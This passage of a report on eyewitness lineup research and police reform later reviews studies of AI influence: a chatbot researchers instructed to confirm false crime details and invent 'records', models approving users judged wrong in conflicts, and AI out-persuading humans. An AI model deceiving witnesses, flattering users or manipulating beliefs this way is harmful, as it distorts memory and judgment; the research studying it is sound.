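Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about how well real witnesses typically remember. The Houston estimates suggest they remember well, perhaps because police prefer to show lineups to people who say they had a good look. But these estimates come from one city, and nobody has a comparable estimate for the child witnesses that Moore and colleagues were most concerned about.

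### Confidence in showups

Most of this research used photographs of several faces. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence also indicates accuracy when a witness sees one live person. At a science festival in Bristol, 229 visitors watched an actor for ten seconds from 12 feet away. About five minutes later, after being told that the person they were about to see might not be the one they had watched, they saw either the same actor or a different one in changed clothes.

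Participants recognised the same actor 86% of the time and wrongly accepted a different one 6% of the time. All 72 people who said the person was "definitely" the one they had seen were right. Of those who said it was definitely someone else, 92% were right. Quick answers tended to be more accurate than slow ones. However, this was an easy test, with a good view, a short delay and nothing to suggest that the actor was a criminal.

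Mickes and colleagues then examined 153 police showups from Denver and Hartford. They couldn't know who was guilty, so they had two retired prosecutors rate the strength of the other evidence. Excluding 11 ambiguous cases, that evidence was strong in 72 of the 79 cases where the witness had high confidence and 35 of the 36 with moderate confidence, but only four of the ten with low confidence. Low confidence therefore seems to be a useful warning in real showups, although ten cases is a very small sample.

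The results for confident witnesses are less impressive than they look, because the other evidence was strong in 81% of all cases, which would make most identifications appear correct even if witnesses weren't very accurate. The prosecutors could also see in the case files how each case had ended, and, as in the Austin comparison, the other evidence may not have been independent of the identification. A suggestive showup can still produce confident mistakes. In a 2022 field experiment by Eisen and colleagues, the suspect stood beside a police officer with his hands positioned as if in handcuffs, and half of the people who wrongly identified him did so with high confidence.

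### The nine recommendations of 2020

In 2020 the American Psychology-Law Society updated its 1998 advice to police. The six authors included both Wells and Wixted. They kept the four original recommendations and added five.

| Recommendation | New in 2020? |
| --- | --- |
| Interview the witness before the lineup | **New** |
| Have evidence for suspecting someone before testing a witness | **New** |
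| Use double-blind administration or an equivalent | No |
| Choose fillers who don't make the suspect stand out | No |
| Tell the witness that the culprit may be absent | No |
| Take a confidence statement immediately | No |
| Record the whole procedure on video | **New** |
| Don't test the same witness with the same suspect again | **New** |
| Avoid showups where possible, and run necessary ones more carefully | **New** |

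An interview before the lineup records the witness's description of the culprit and her account of how well she saw him before a suspect's face or an officer's comment can change them. It also lets the police ask whether she has seen pictures of a possible culprit online, which partly answers the objection about earlier contamination. The requirement for evidence addresses the problem shown in the table of suspect picks, where the same confident witnesses were much less reliable when few suspects were guilty. It limits whom the police may place in a lineup as a suspect, whereas all four rules from 1998 concerned how to run the lineup.

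The 1998 paper only encouraged video recording. Recording matters more now that confidence counts as evidence of accuracy, because a judge needs to know exactly what the witness said and what she had heard beforehand. None of the nine recommendations specifies whether police should show the faces together or one at a time.

Mickes told Science Focus that police get irritated because researchers once told them that a witness's confidence didn't matter and now tell them that it does. But the advice to record confidence immediately hasn't changed since 1998, so a department that followed it would already have the records that researchers now consider so informative.

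## How far police practice has changed, 2007–2026

Police departments didn't have to adopt the psychologists' 2020 recommendations, but state legislatures can require changes by law. *The Law and Science of Eyewitness Evidence* (Albright and Garrett, 2022) counts 24 state statutes on identification procedures and 29 states with model policies that departments can copy or adapt.

National bodies also publish rules, but local police usually don't have to follow them. The International Association of Chiefs of Police issued a model policy in 2016, developed with the Innocence Project and a Massachusetts police chief. It recommends double-blind administration whenever possible, a confidence statement and a video recording, but is "not intended to be a national standard". The Commission on Accreditation for Law Enforcement Agencies (CALEA) sets standards for departments that apply for its accreditation.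 In January 2017 Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, sent a memo on photo arrays to the Justice Department's own investigators and prosecutors, but it doesn't bind city police or sheriffs, who investigate most crimes.

### Four state laws

North Carolina's *Eyewitness Identification Reform Act* (2007) sets out the whole identification procedure. Texas and Minnesota instead require every agency to have a written policy and list what it must contain. Indiana passed its first law on the subject in 2025. All four states call for fillers who fit the witness's description, a warning that the culprit may be absent, and a confidence statement.

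| | North Carolina (2007) | Texas (2011, amended 2017) | Minnesota (2020) | Indiana (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the rules are | Statute | Agency's written policy | Agency's written policy, close to the state's model | Statute |
| Double-blind administration | Required, or an approved equivalent | Policy must provide for it or for another safeguard | Required, or a photo array the officer can't follow | Not required |
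| After a breach | Judge considers it, and jury may hear about it | Evidence stays admissible | Admissibility doesn't change | Defence can cite it to support a claim of misidentification |

A detailed statute gives officers a definite rule but can be slow to correct. North Carolina's act requires police to show faces one at a time, as many psychologists recommended in 2007. Legislators amended the act in 2015 and 2019, adding rules on showups, but kept this requirement even though the evidence was by then against it.

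Texas could have had the same problem, because an earlier bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 663*, would have made sequential lineups compulsory. The law passed in 2011 doesn't require a particular format. According to the text on FindLaw, each policy must rest on credible research, and an institute at Sam Houston State University must review the state's model policy every two years. Agencies must review their own policies the following year. Minnesota's statute, *Eyewitness Identification Policies Required* (2020), gave agencies until February 2021 to adopt a policy but sets no date for reviewing it.

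Albright and Garrett expect new research to change police policies and statutes faster than it changes constitutional law. The Texas law makes that possible, but North Carolina's requirement remains in force although the science behind it is out of date, much like the Manson test.

### What happens when police break the rules

North Carolina has the strongest general sanctions of the four states. A judge must consider any breach when deciding whether to suppress an identification, and the defence can use the breach to argue that the witness is mistaken. If either side presents evidence about compliance at trial, the judge must tell jurors that they may consider it. A defendant who alleges a breach can still lose. In *State v. Reaves-Smith* (2020), the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld a conviction for attempted robbery although the trial judge had admitted a disputed showup and had not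 instructed the jury on the alleged breaches.

Texas normally excludes evidence that police obtain by breaking state law, but under its lineup statute, failing to follow the lineup policy doesn't make an identification inadmissible. A 2017 amendment lets a witness who has already picked the defendant from a lineup identify him in court only if the jury also learns the details of each earlier identification, including how the police conducted it. If a witness who is confident at trial was hesitant at the lineup, the jury therefore learns that too.

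But the condition covers only earlier lineups in which the witness picked the defendant. As worded, it doesn't apply to a witness who rejected him in the only lineup she saw and then identifies him for the first time in court. It also leaves out showups. Jurors may still learn about the earlier lineup or showup in those cases, but this provision doesn't require it.

Minnesota's statute does not change the rules on admissibility or penalize an officer who ignores the policy. A police chief can still discipline the officer, but only if the chief finds out. Discipline may matter more than a sanction at trial, since most cases end in plea bargains.

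### What Indiana left out

Before 2025, Indiana had no uniform lineup procedure. The Indiana Lawyer's *State legislation would change police lineups* reports that the original bill included double-blind administration, neutral instructions, rules on fillers, and confidence statements. The version the Senate passed unanimously in February no longer included the first two. A House committee then restored the instructions by consent, according to Legislative Update's *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), but the final law doesn't require double-blind administration.

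Neither the Indiana Lawyer nor the Innocence Project, which campaigned for the bill, explains the cut. Staffing is a plausible reason, because small departments elsewhere have struggled to find a second officer. But it would be a weak reason to drop the rule altogether, since Minnesota lets an officer who knows who the suspect is run a photo array as long as he can't see which photograph the witness is viewing.

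The version that left the Senate committee forbade anyone to say anything to the witness that might influence her choice. That rule covers a detective who says "Look again at number three", but not one who leans forward, perhaps without knowing it, when she reaches number three. Sanford (2025) writes in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* that the Innocence Project will keep pressing for double-blind lineups. The law took effect on 1 July 2025. It recommends video recording of in-person identifications where possible (BillTrack50, 2025).

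Florida has nearly the opposite gap. Its statute requires neutral instructions and double-blind administration or an equivalent, but its list of procedures doesn't include fillers or confidence statements. The Florida Senate's *SB 1202* (2026) would have added both, and would have required police to record every identification procedure and to test a witness only once with the same suspect. It would also have restricted showups and first-time identifications in court. The bill died in the Senate's Criminal Justice Committee on 13 March 2026, and a similar House bill, *HB 875*, died in a subcommittee the same day.

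### What agencies told two national surveys

The best national evidence on what police say they do, as opposed to what statutes require, comes from two surveys, one by the Police Executive Research Forum and a follow-up by the National Policing Institute, a research organisation. Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025) report the follow-up in *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups*.

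According to its summary on a Justice Department website, the National Policing Institute conducted the survey in 2020. But according to the more specific full report, agencies received the survey between July and November 2021, and most questions concerned 2019. The earlier survey was published in 2013 but dates from 2011. The comparison therefore spans about a decade and does not cover Indiana's law or any other recent change.

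| What agencies reported | Earlier survey | 2021 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy on photo arrays | 36% | 92% |
| Written policy on showups | 23% | 92% |
| Video recording of photo arrays | 21% | 48% |
| Video recording of showups | 32% | 53% |
| Confidence statement after a photo array | 85% | 84% |
| Confidence statement after a showup | 85% | 72% |
| Photo array: witness told the culprit may be absent | 84% | 86% |
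| Photo array: witness told she needn't choose anyone | 56% | 89% |
| Agency uses showups | 62% | 64% |

Written policies have changed the most. Standard spoken instructions for photo arrays have also become more common, with 85% of agencies using them, up from 43%. But use of the warning that the culprit may be absent has barely increased. About one agency in seven still omits it from photo arrays, which a shortage of staff or money can't explain.

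Showups remain about as common as before, and 67% of agencies allow them while the suspect is in handcuffs. The share of agencies that ask for a confidence statement after a showup fell from 85% to 72%. Amendola and colleagues suggest that officers with body cameras may no longer bother to ask for one, although the camera can't record an answer if the officer doesn't ask. The two surveys also worded this question differently, which may account for part of the fall.

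The survey is least informative about double-blind administration. Agencies reported who knew which photograph showed the suspect. The case detective knew in 55% of agencies, the officer running the array in 27%, the prosecutor in 5%, and none of them in 13%. Amendola and colleagues infer that the last group probably uses double-blind administration. But even when the case detective knows which photograph shows the suspect, a colleague who doesn't know can run the array. The true share of agencies using double-blind administration could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 73%, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure it properly.

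### What the answers can't show

Only 187 of the 839 agencies replied (22.3%), and 48 of those answered just ten key questions. The 92% figure for written policies is based on 73 agencies. The rise from 36% to 92% is too large to be due to chance, even with so few replies, but part of it could be due to a difference in which agencies replied. If agencies with a policy were four times as likely to reply as those without one, a true figure of 75% would appear as 92%.

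Amendola and colleagues argue that low response rates often cause little bias, and that questions about policy facts are less prone to it than questions about opinions. They also weighted the answers by agency type, size and region. Weighting can't correct the bias that results if agencies ignored the survey because they had no lineup policy. Still, the increase is so large that much of it is probably real.

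It is harder to know whether officers follow the policies. Commanders and other senior leaders completed 82% of the surveys, and they may not know what a detective says in an interview room. Small changes in wording also produced different answers. While 86% of agencies said they tell officers to avoid giving feedback after a photo array, only 63% said they prohibit it.

The North Carolina, Texas and Minnesota statutes don't require audits that compare a sample of actual lineups with the rules. The closest thing to an audit is the four-city trial. About a quarter of its lineups weren't double-blind, and departments that nobody is watching may well do worse.

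### Why most agencies still show one face at a time

In the 2021 survey, 61% of agencies used only sequential photo arrays, 24% used only simultaneous ones, and 13% allowed both. Just 34% said they knew of research suggesting that the sequential format may not be better. This lack of awareness partly explains why most agencies still used the sequential format, but some would have reasons to keep it even if they had read the newer research.

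One reason is the law. In North Carolina, a chief who follows the debate closely must still use sequential lineups. Across the survey, 12% of agencies said their state required the format and another 35% said their state recommended it. Professional guidance is mixed. The police chiefs' model policy accepts both formats, but a table by Amendola and colleagues lists CALEA's 2023 standards as preferring sequential arrays. (Their text says that none of the main bodies prefers either.)

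The sequential format also spread alongside double-blind administration. Reformers had often recommended the two together, and some agencies confused them in their survey comments. The police chiefs' policy may reinforce the link, because the only method it describes in detail for an officer who knows the suspect is the folder shuffle, which shows one photograph at a time. A department without suitable software might therefore keep sequential arrays to protect witnesses from the officer's influence. That would be sensible, because the advantage of simultaneous lineups is modest.

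Agencies that switched to sequential arrays years ago were following the best-known advice of the time. One agency reported in the survey that it had seen fewer positive identifications since switching, but that it now had stronger investigative tools and relied less on eyewitnesses.

### Why practice lags behind research

Medical researchers have estimated that findings take about 17 years to reach ordinary practice, and Amendola and colleagues think policing may be similar. They attribute much of the delay to the lack of a single authority that keeps the guidance current. The National Institute of Justice brought police, lawyers and scientists together for its 1999 guide but has never brought together a similar group to update it. Agencies now have to choose among advice from states, professional associations, scientific bodies and companies that sell ready-made policies.

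Few agencies consult scientific bodies when they set or change their rules on photo arrays. 68% consulted prosecutors and 53% a professional association, while only 12% used the Justice Department's 2017 memo, 11% the 1999 guide and 4% the National Research Council's 2014 report. The figures for the three documents may be too low, because for each document, about half of the agencies didn't know whether they had used it. The research could also have reached them indirectly, for example through the police chiefs' policy. But the pattern suggests that a psychologist who wants to change a department's procedures should start with the local prosecutor.

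There are also more ordinary obstacles to change. The National Research Council's report is technical and 154 pages long, and the 2020 recommendations appeared in a psychology journal. Universities seldom reward researchers for explaining their results to police. One agency said its state had ordered new training that nobody had created, and another complained of "the constant changes and opinions about witness identification".

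That complaint is fair about lineup format and the value of confidence, because researchers did change their advice on both. It is less fair about double-blind administration and prompt confidence statements, which psychologists have recommended since 1998. With a 17-year lag, both would have been routine by 2015. Small agencies were the least likely to record witnesses' early confidence, even though they were the most likely to know that it can predict accuracy, so ignorance of the research doesn't explain why some agencies don't ask witnesses how sure they are.

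Amendola and her co-author Laura Mickes have also published evidence supporting simultaneous lineups in the debate about lineup format. Their proposal for a new national working group is sensible whichever format is better. However, a new group could deadlock over double-blind administration, as the 1999 group did. Even a unanimous guide would need a legislature, a prosecutor or a police chief to enforce it.

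### Witnesses forget how the police ran the lineup

If police don't record a lineup, a defence lawyer may have to ask the witness what the officer said. Hunter and Charman (2026), in *Examining Eyewitnesses' Memories for Lineup Procedures*, tested how well witnesses can answer. They showed 190 students a mock crime and then a lineup, with either biased or unbiased instructions. Afterwards, they told some students that they had chosen correctly and gave the others no feedback.

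A week later, the researchers asked the students what had happened. Some questions were neutral, and others implied that the procedure had been proper or improper. The students remembered the feedback well but the instructions poorly. Leading questions made their accounts of the instructions less accurate and had a smaller effect on their memory of the feedback. The misinformation effect therefore applies to memories of the lineup as well as memories of the crime.

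In states such as New Jersey, a defendant needs some evidence of suggestion to get a hearing. Without a recording, he may have to rely on the witness to remember the part of the procedure that the students in the study remembered worst. The study used students and a delay of only a week. Real witnesses may take the identification more seriously, but they often have to recall it after many months.

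Witnesses' mistakes can also hurt the prosecution. Ghelman (2026), in *Are eyewitnesses certain that what they remember is true?*, explains that a witness may remember an error the police never made, which casts doubt on a sound identification. Police who followed the rules therefore also have a reason to want a recording.

To be useful, the recording has to start before the officer reads the instructions, and it needs video because sound alone would miss a nod or a glance. North Carolina's act requires video of "live identification procedures" where practical, so it may not cover photo arrays. Minnesota's minimum requirements don't mention recording. In the 2021 survey, 16% of agencies said their state required video of photo arrays, while 48% said they required it themselves.

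## AI as a new source of suggestion to witnesses, 2024–2026

Rules about suggestion mostly govern what police officers say and do. But police now use AI to look for suspects. In several American states, officers file incident reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). A witness can also discuss a crime with a chatbot before any officer interviews her. Since 2024, researchers have adapted the misinformation experiments to test whether AI can change what people remember.

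### A chatbot that confirms false details

For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group of fifty was then asked no questions. The other three groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

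The first of these groups filled in an online form. The second typed answers to a chatbot that asked the same questions from a script. The third used a generative chatbot that also asked the scripted questions but used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write its own reply to each answer. Both chatbot groups believed they were dealing with an AI police interviewer. Everyone then answered questions about the video on a seven-point scale, and almost all did so again a week later. The researchers counted a false memory each time an answer about one of the five false details leaned towards yes.

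| Group | False memories the same day | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people, since each person could have up to five false memories.

The scripted chatbot's result didn't differ significantly from the form's, so being questioned by a chatbot seems to matter little in itself. The generative chatbot's replies mattered more. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to treat the false answers as correct, and usually to add supporting detail. When a participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct, that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and that such attention to detail was commendable. Another participant rightly doubted that any robber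 had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match "the records we have" and that few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported seeing it.

These replies resemble the confirming comment in the 1998 feedback experiment, except that they concern details of the crime. The chatbot experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than a careless detective, because no human asked the questions. It also can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead a witness, because the researchers made this one do so. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors could be more or less misleading.

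A week later, the gap in false memories between the generative group and people who had not been questioned had shrunk from about 26 points to 16. False memories hardly changed in the generative group but nearly doubled in the other, perhaps because the first memory test had mentioned the false details to everyone. Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the generative group. But anyone with a false memory scored at least 1 out of 3 for confidence, and the average without questioning was 0.475, so the averages must include people who had no false memories. Much of the difference may reflect how many people the chatbot misled rather than how sure they were.

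There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model. The closest later work is an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, in which 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, while others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than the misleading summary. The honest chatbot provides a useful comparison that Chan and colleagues lacked. However, the participants had only read about the events, and the researchers tested them immediately.

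*Synthetic Human Memories* (2025) tested whether AI-altered images can give people false memories. People looked at photographs and later saw the same photographs again, versions altered by AI, or AI-generated videos made from the altered versions. Those who saw these videos had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals. This is a reason not to show a witness security footage that AI has "enhanced", although the experiment didn't involve a crime.

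A witness may also ask a chatbot for help with her statement. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second video of a robbery and then write a statement with a GPT chatbot. Some used the ordinary version, others one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. Users of the ordinary version sometimes asked it what details they might have missed, although it hadn't seen the robbery. Among users of the protocol version, the sense of how clearly they remembered the event corresponded better to what they actually recalled. The study is very small and had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether either version did harm.

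### Summaries that contradict what people saw

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested AI summaries of a crash, using two 25-second animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The clips differed mainly in the road sign, a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other, as in the 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues.

The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual summaries of the clips. Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. This shows that a fluent summary can leave out the main event, but 20 summaries of two clips can't establish a general error rate, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

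In the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips and read a summary of it one or two days later. Some of the summaries named the wrong sign.

| | Named the right sign in 2026 | Named the right sign in 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After accurate information | 83.6% | 75% |
| After misleading information | 44.8% | 41% |

The two experiments differed in many ways, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the similarity suggests that AI text affects memory much as a misleading questionnaire did almost fifty years ago, and has no special power to distort it. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the summary. Labeling a summary "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to protect a witness.

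The drop from 84% to 45% probably overstates the damage. An accurate summary may have reminded people of a sign they had forgotten, so people who read no summary might have scored below 84%. McCloskey and Zaragoza's old objection also applies, because someone who never noticed the sign could reasonably choose the one in the summary. SmarterArticles explains that the researchers added the wrong sign by editing AI-written summaries, so it wasn't a spontaneous AI error. The models' most striking mistake was an omission, and this experiment didn't test how omissions affect memory.

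Police departments that use AI to draft reports usually rely on the officer to correct the draft. The officer is often a witness too, and if the draft has changed her memory, she can't use that memory to find the mistake. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to reduce this risk. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired participants' memory of the incident, but this effect was largely absent when they actively looked for errors or watched body-camera footage.

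The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, more cautiously describes the protection as partial. Participants also only read about the incident, whereas an officer would have been there. Footage is the better safeguard in principle because it doesn't depend on memory. But many crimes aren't filmed, and an officer can always write down what she remembers before opening the AI-generated draft.

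### When a face search finds a lookalike

A face-recognition system compares a picture of the culprit, for example from a security camera, with a database of photographs such as police mugshots. It returns the people whose faces are most similar. If the culprit isn't in the database, the search may still return somebody, and the top result will be the innocent person whose face the software rates as most similar to the culprit's.

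If the police put this person in a lineup, the one-sixth rule fails even when every filler fits the witness's description, because the suspect also resembles the culprit in ways she never described. Even a witness with a good memory may pick him.

In a hypothetical set of cases, half of the suspects found by face searches are guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 50% of the time.

| How often witnesses pick an innocent suspect | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
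| --- | --- |
| 6%, because he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do | 89% |
| 18%, because he looks somewhat more like the culprit | 74% |
| 40%, because he looks very much like the culprit | 56% |

In the last row, the lineup adds almost nothing to the 50% that the police started with. A detective might still think he has two independent pieces of evidence, the match and the witness, when both depend on the same resemblance. A confidence statement taken right away may not reveal the problem, because the finding that confident witnesses are highly accurate depends on the assumption that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than a filler does.

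Better fillers are hard to find. Police could look further down the list of matches for people who resemble the culprit equally well, but a filler must be known to be innocent, and one of those people may be the culprit.

In 2023, Detroit police investigating a carjacking ran a face search on security footage of a woman connected with the crime, and it returned a 2015 mugshot of Porcha Woodruff. The victim then picked Woodruff from a photo array. Police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the footage wasn't visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case about a month later.

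### What courts and police have done about matches

A federal judge in Kentucky has allowed a lawsuit over an arrest based on a face recognition match to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank at the time. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing.

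On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith saw good reason to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. According to the complaint, under the department's own policy, a match was only a lead.

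This ruling could make lineups after a match more common, because a witness is often the easiest source of corroboration. If so, it would do little for someone like Woodruff, whose match the victim had "corroborated". A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill on arrest warrants that could have the same weakness, unless it also requires more than a lineup built on the match.

Detroit has a stricter rule. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested for watch theft after a face match and a photo lineup. Under the settlement, police may not hold a photo lineup based on a face match unless they also have independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Florida's failed bill *HB 875*, as published by the Florida Senate, would have applied a similar rule across the state. It also would have required a photograph showing how the suspect looked at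 the time of the crime, which might have helped Woodruff.

Such rules work only if the other evidence is independent. Stolen goods in the suspect's home would count. A colleague who says the suspect looks like the man in the security footage adds much less, because her judgment rests on the same resemblance the software detected.

The defence also needs to know that a search took place. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the face-recognition system that had led police to a robbery suspect, whom witnesses then picked from a photo array. Without that information, a lawyer could check that the fillers fitted the description but might not learn that software had chosen the suspect for resembling the culprit.

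### Fillers who don't exist

AI can also produce the fillers, the other faces shown alongside the suspect's in a lineup. Police sometimes struggle to find five suitable fillers in a database, but an image generator can create faces that fit the witness's description. No generated filler can be the person who committed the crime, and police don't have to use real people's photographs as fillers.

In a lineup with AI-generated fillers, the suspect's photograph may be the only real one. Generated faces may have smoother skin or more even lighting, so a witness might be drawn to the real photograph without knowing why. Raoul Bell and his colleagues tested this in 2024. They found no bias towards the suspect in lineups with AI-generated fillers, and less bias than in their earlier lineups with fillers from a photograph database. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for other image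 generators or for grainy police photographs.

SmarterArticles' *Too Average to Be Real* (2026) reports that Curt Carlson, a psychologist at East Texas A&M University, and his team won a $100,000 grant in September 2026 for further lineup experiments, in which witnesses will wear eye-tracking glasses. The glasses should show whether people look longer at the real photograph and which parts of each face they examine. The team also plans to apply for $1.3 million to extend the work over three years. The experiments are still only planned, so there are no results yet.

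A police department can check a particular lineup itself by showing the photographs to people who know nothing about the crime and asking which one looks different from the rest. If many more than a sixth of them choose the suspect from a six-photo lineup, the lineup is unfair.

### Where the lineup rules fall short

| Source of suggestion | What existing rules or advice already cover | What they can miss |
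| --- | --- | --- |
| Police chatbot that questions a witness | Guidance on interviews favours open questions | Lineup laws mostly don't cover earlier interviews |
| Witness's own chatbot, or a summary she reads | New Jersey and Oregon judges can consider suggestion by private people | The federal test excludes suggestion that police didn't arrange |
| Lineup built on a face match | The 2020 recommendations call for evidence against a suspect before a lineup | A department may treat the match as that evidence |
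| AI-generated fillers | The suspect mustn't stand out | Fillers can fit the description and still look artificial |

Double-blind administration doesn't help when the suspect is a lookalike, because the resemblance remains even if the officer doesn't know who the suspect is. Neutral instructions may discourage a witness who is guessing, but not one who thinks she recognises the face. A rule to address this problem has to apply when police decide whom to put in the lineup.

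The rules on fillers can cover generated faces with a small change, such as a requirement to test whether the suspect's photograph looks different from the others. Definitions of a filler may also need to change, because *HB 875* described one as "a person or a photograph of a person", and a generated face is arguably neither.

Private chatbot use is harder to regulate. After *Perry*, a federal judge has no reason to apply the constitutional test when a witness picks up a false detail from her own phone. Police can still ask, in the interview before the lineup, whether she has discussed the crime with a chatbot or read a summary of it. If she still has the conversation, investigators can compare its exact wording with her account, which is rarely possible when the suggestion came from a friend.

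## Making enforceable rules from evidence of AI influence

Few people will ever describe a crime to a police chatbot, but hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics and their personal lives. AI influence is a change that an AI system causes in what people remember, believe or do, and researchers measure it with experiments. Apart from memory, they have mostly studied persuasion, in which the AI argues for a position, and sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear. Lawmakers who want to limit such influence are in roughly the same position as police reformers in the 1990s, because they have experimental evidence and need rules that somebody can check.

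### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further and the AI moved them about 13 points further.

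Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

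In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI changed what people did as well as what they said, although the stakes were small.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. When 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

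Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

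Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. His result reflects both the strength of the chatbot's arguments and how many chances it had to make them. A companion chatbot that discusses a user's marriage every night has many more chances, so his result may not apply.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

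*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but eleven AI models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. After eight exchanges, people whose chatbot approved rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot disapproved. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, with 801 people, believing the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no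 significant difference to these judgments.

The other chatbot disapproved, so the one-point gap may be partly due to criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, and they explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found smaller effects. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day or used none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a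 conflict didn't make users blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

Developers can't count on customers to abandon sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

### What binds developers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025). The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, so the ban probably wouldn't cover an AI that persuades people with accurate facts. National authorities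 enforce the ban, an arrangement that Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as highly fragmented.

The Commission itself enforces a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, but each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

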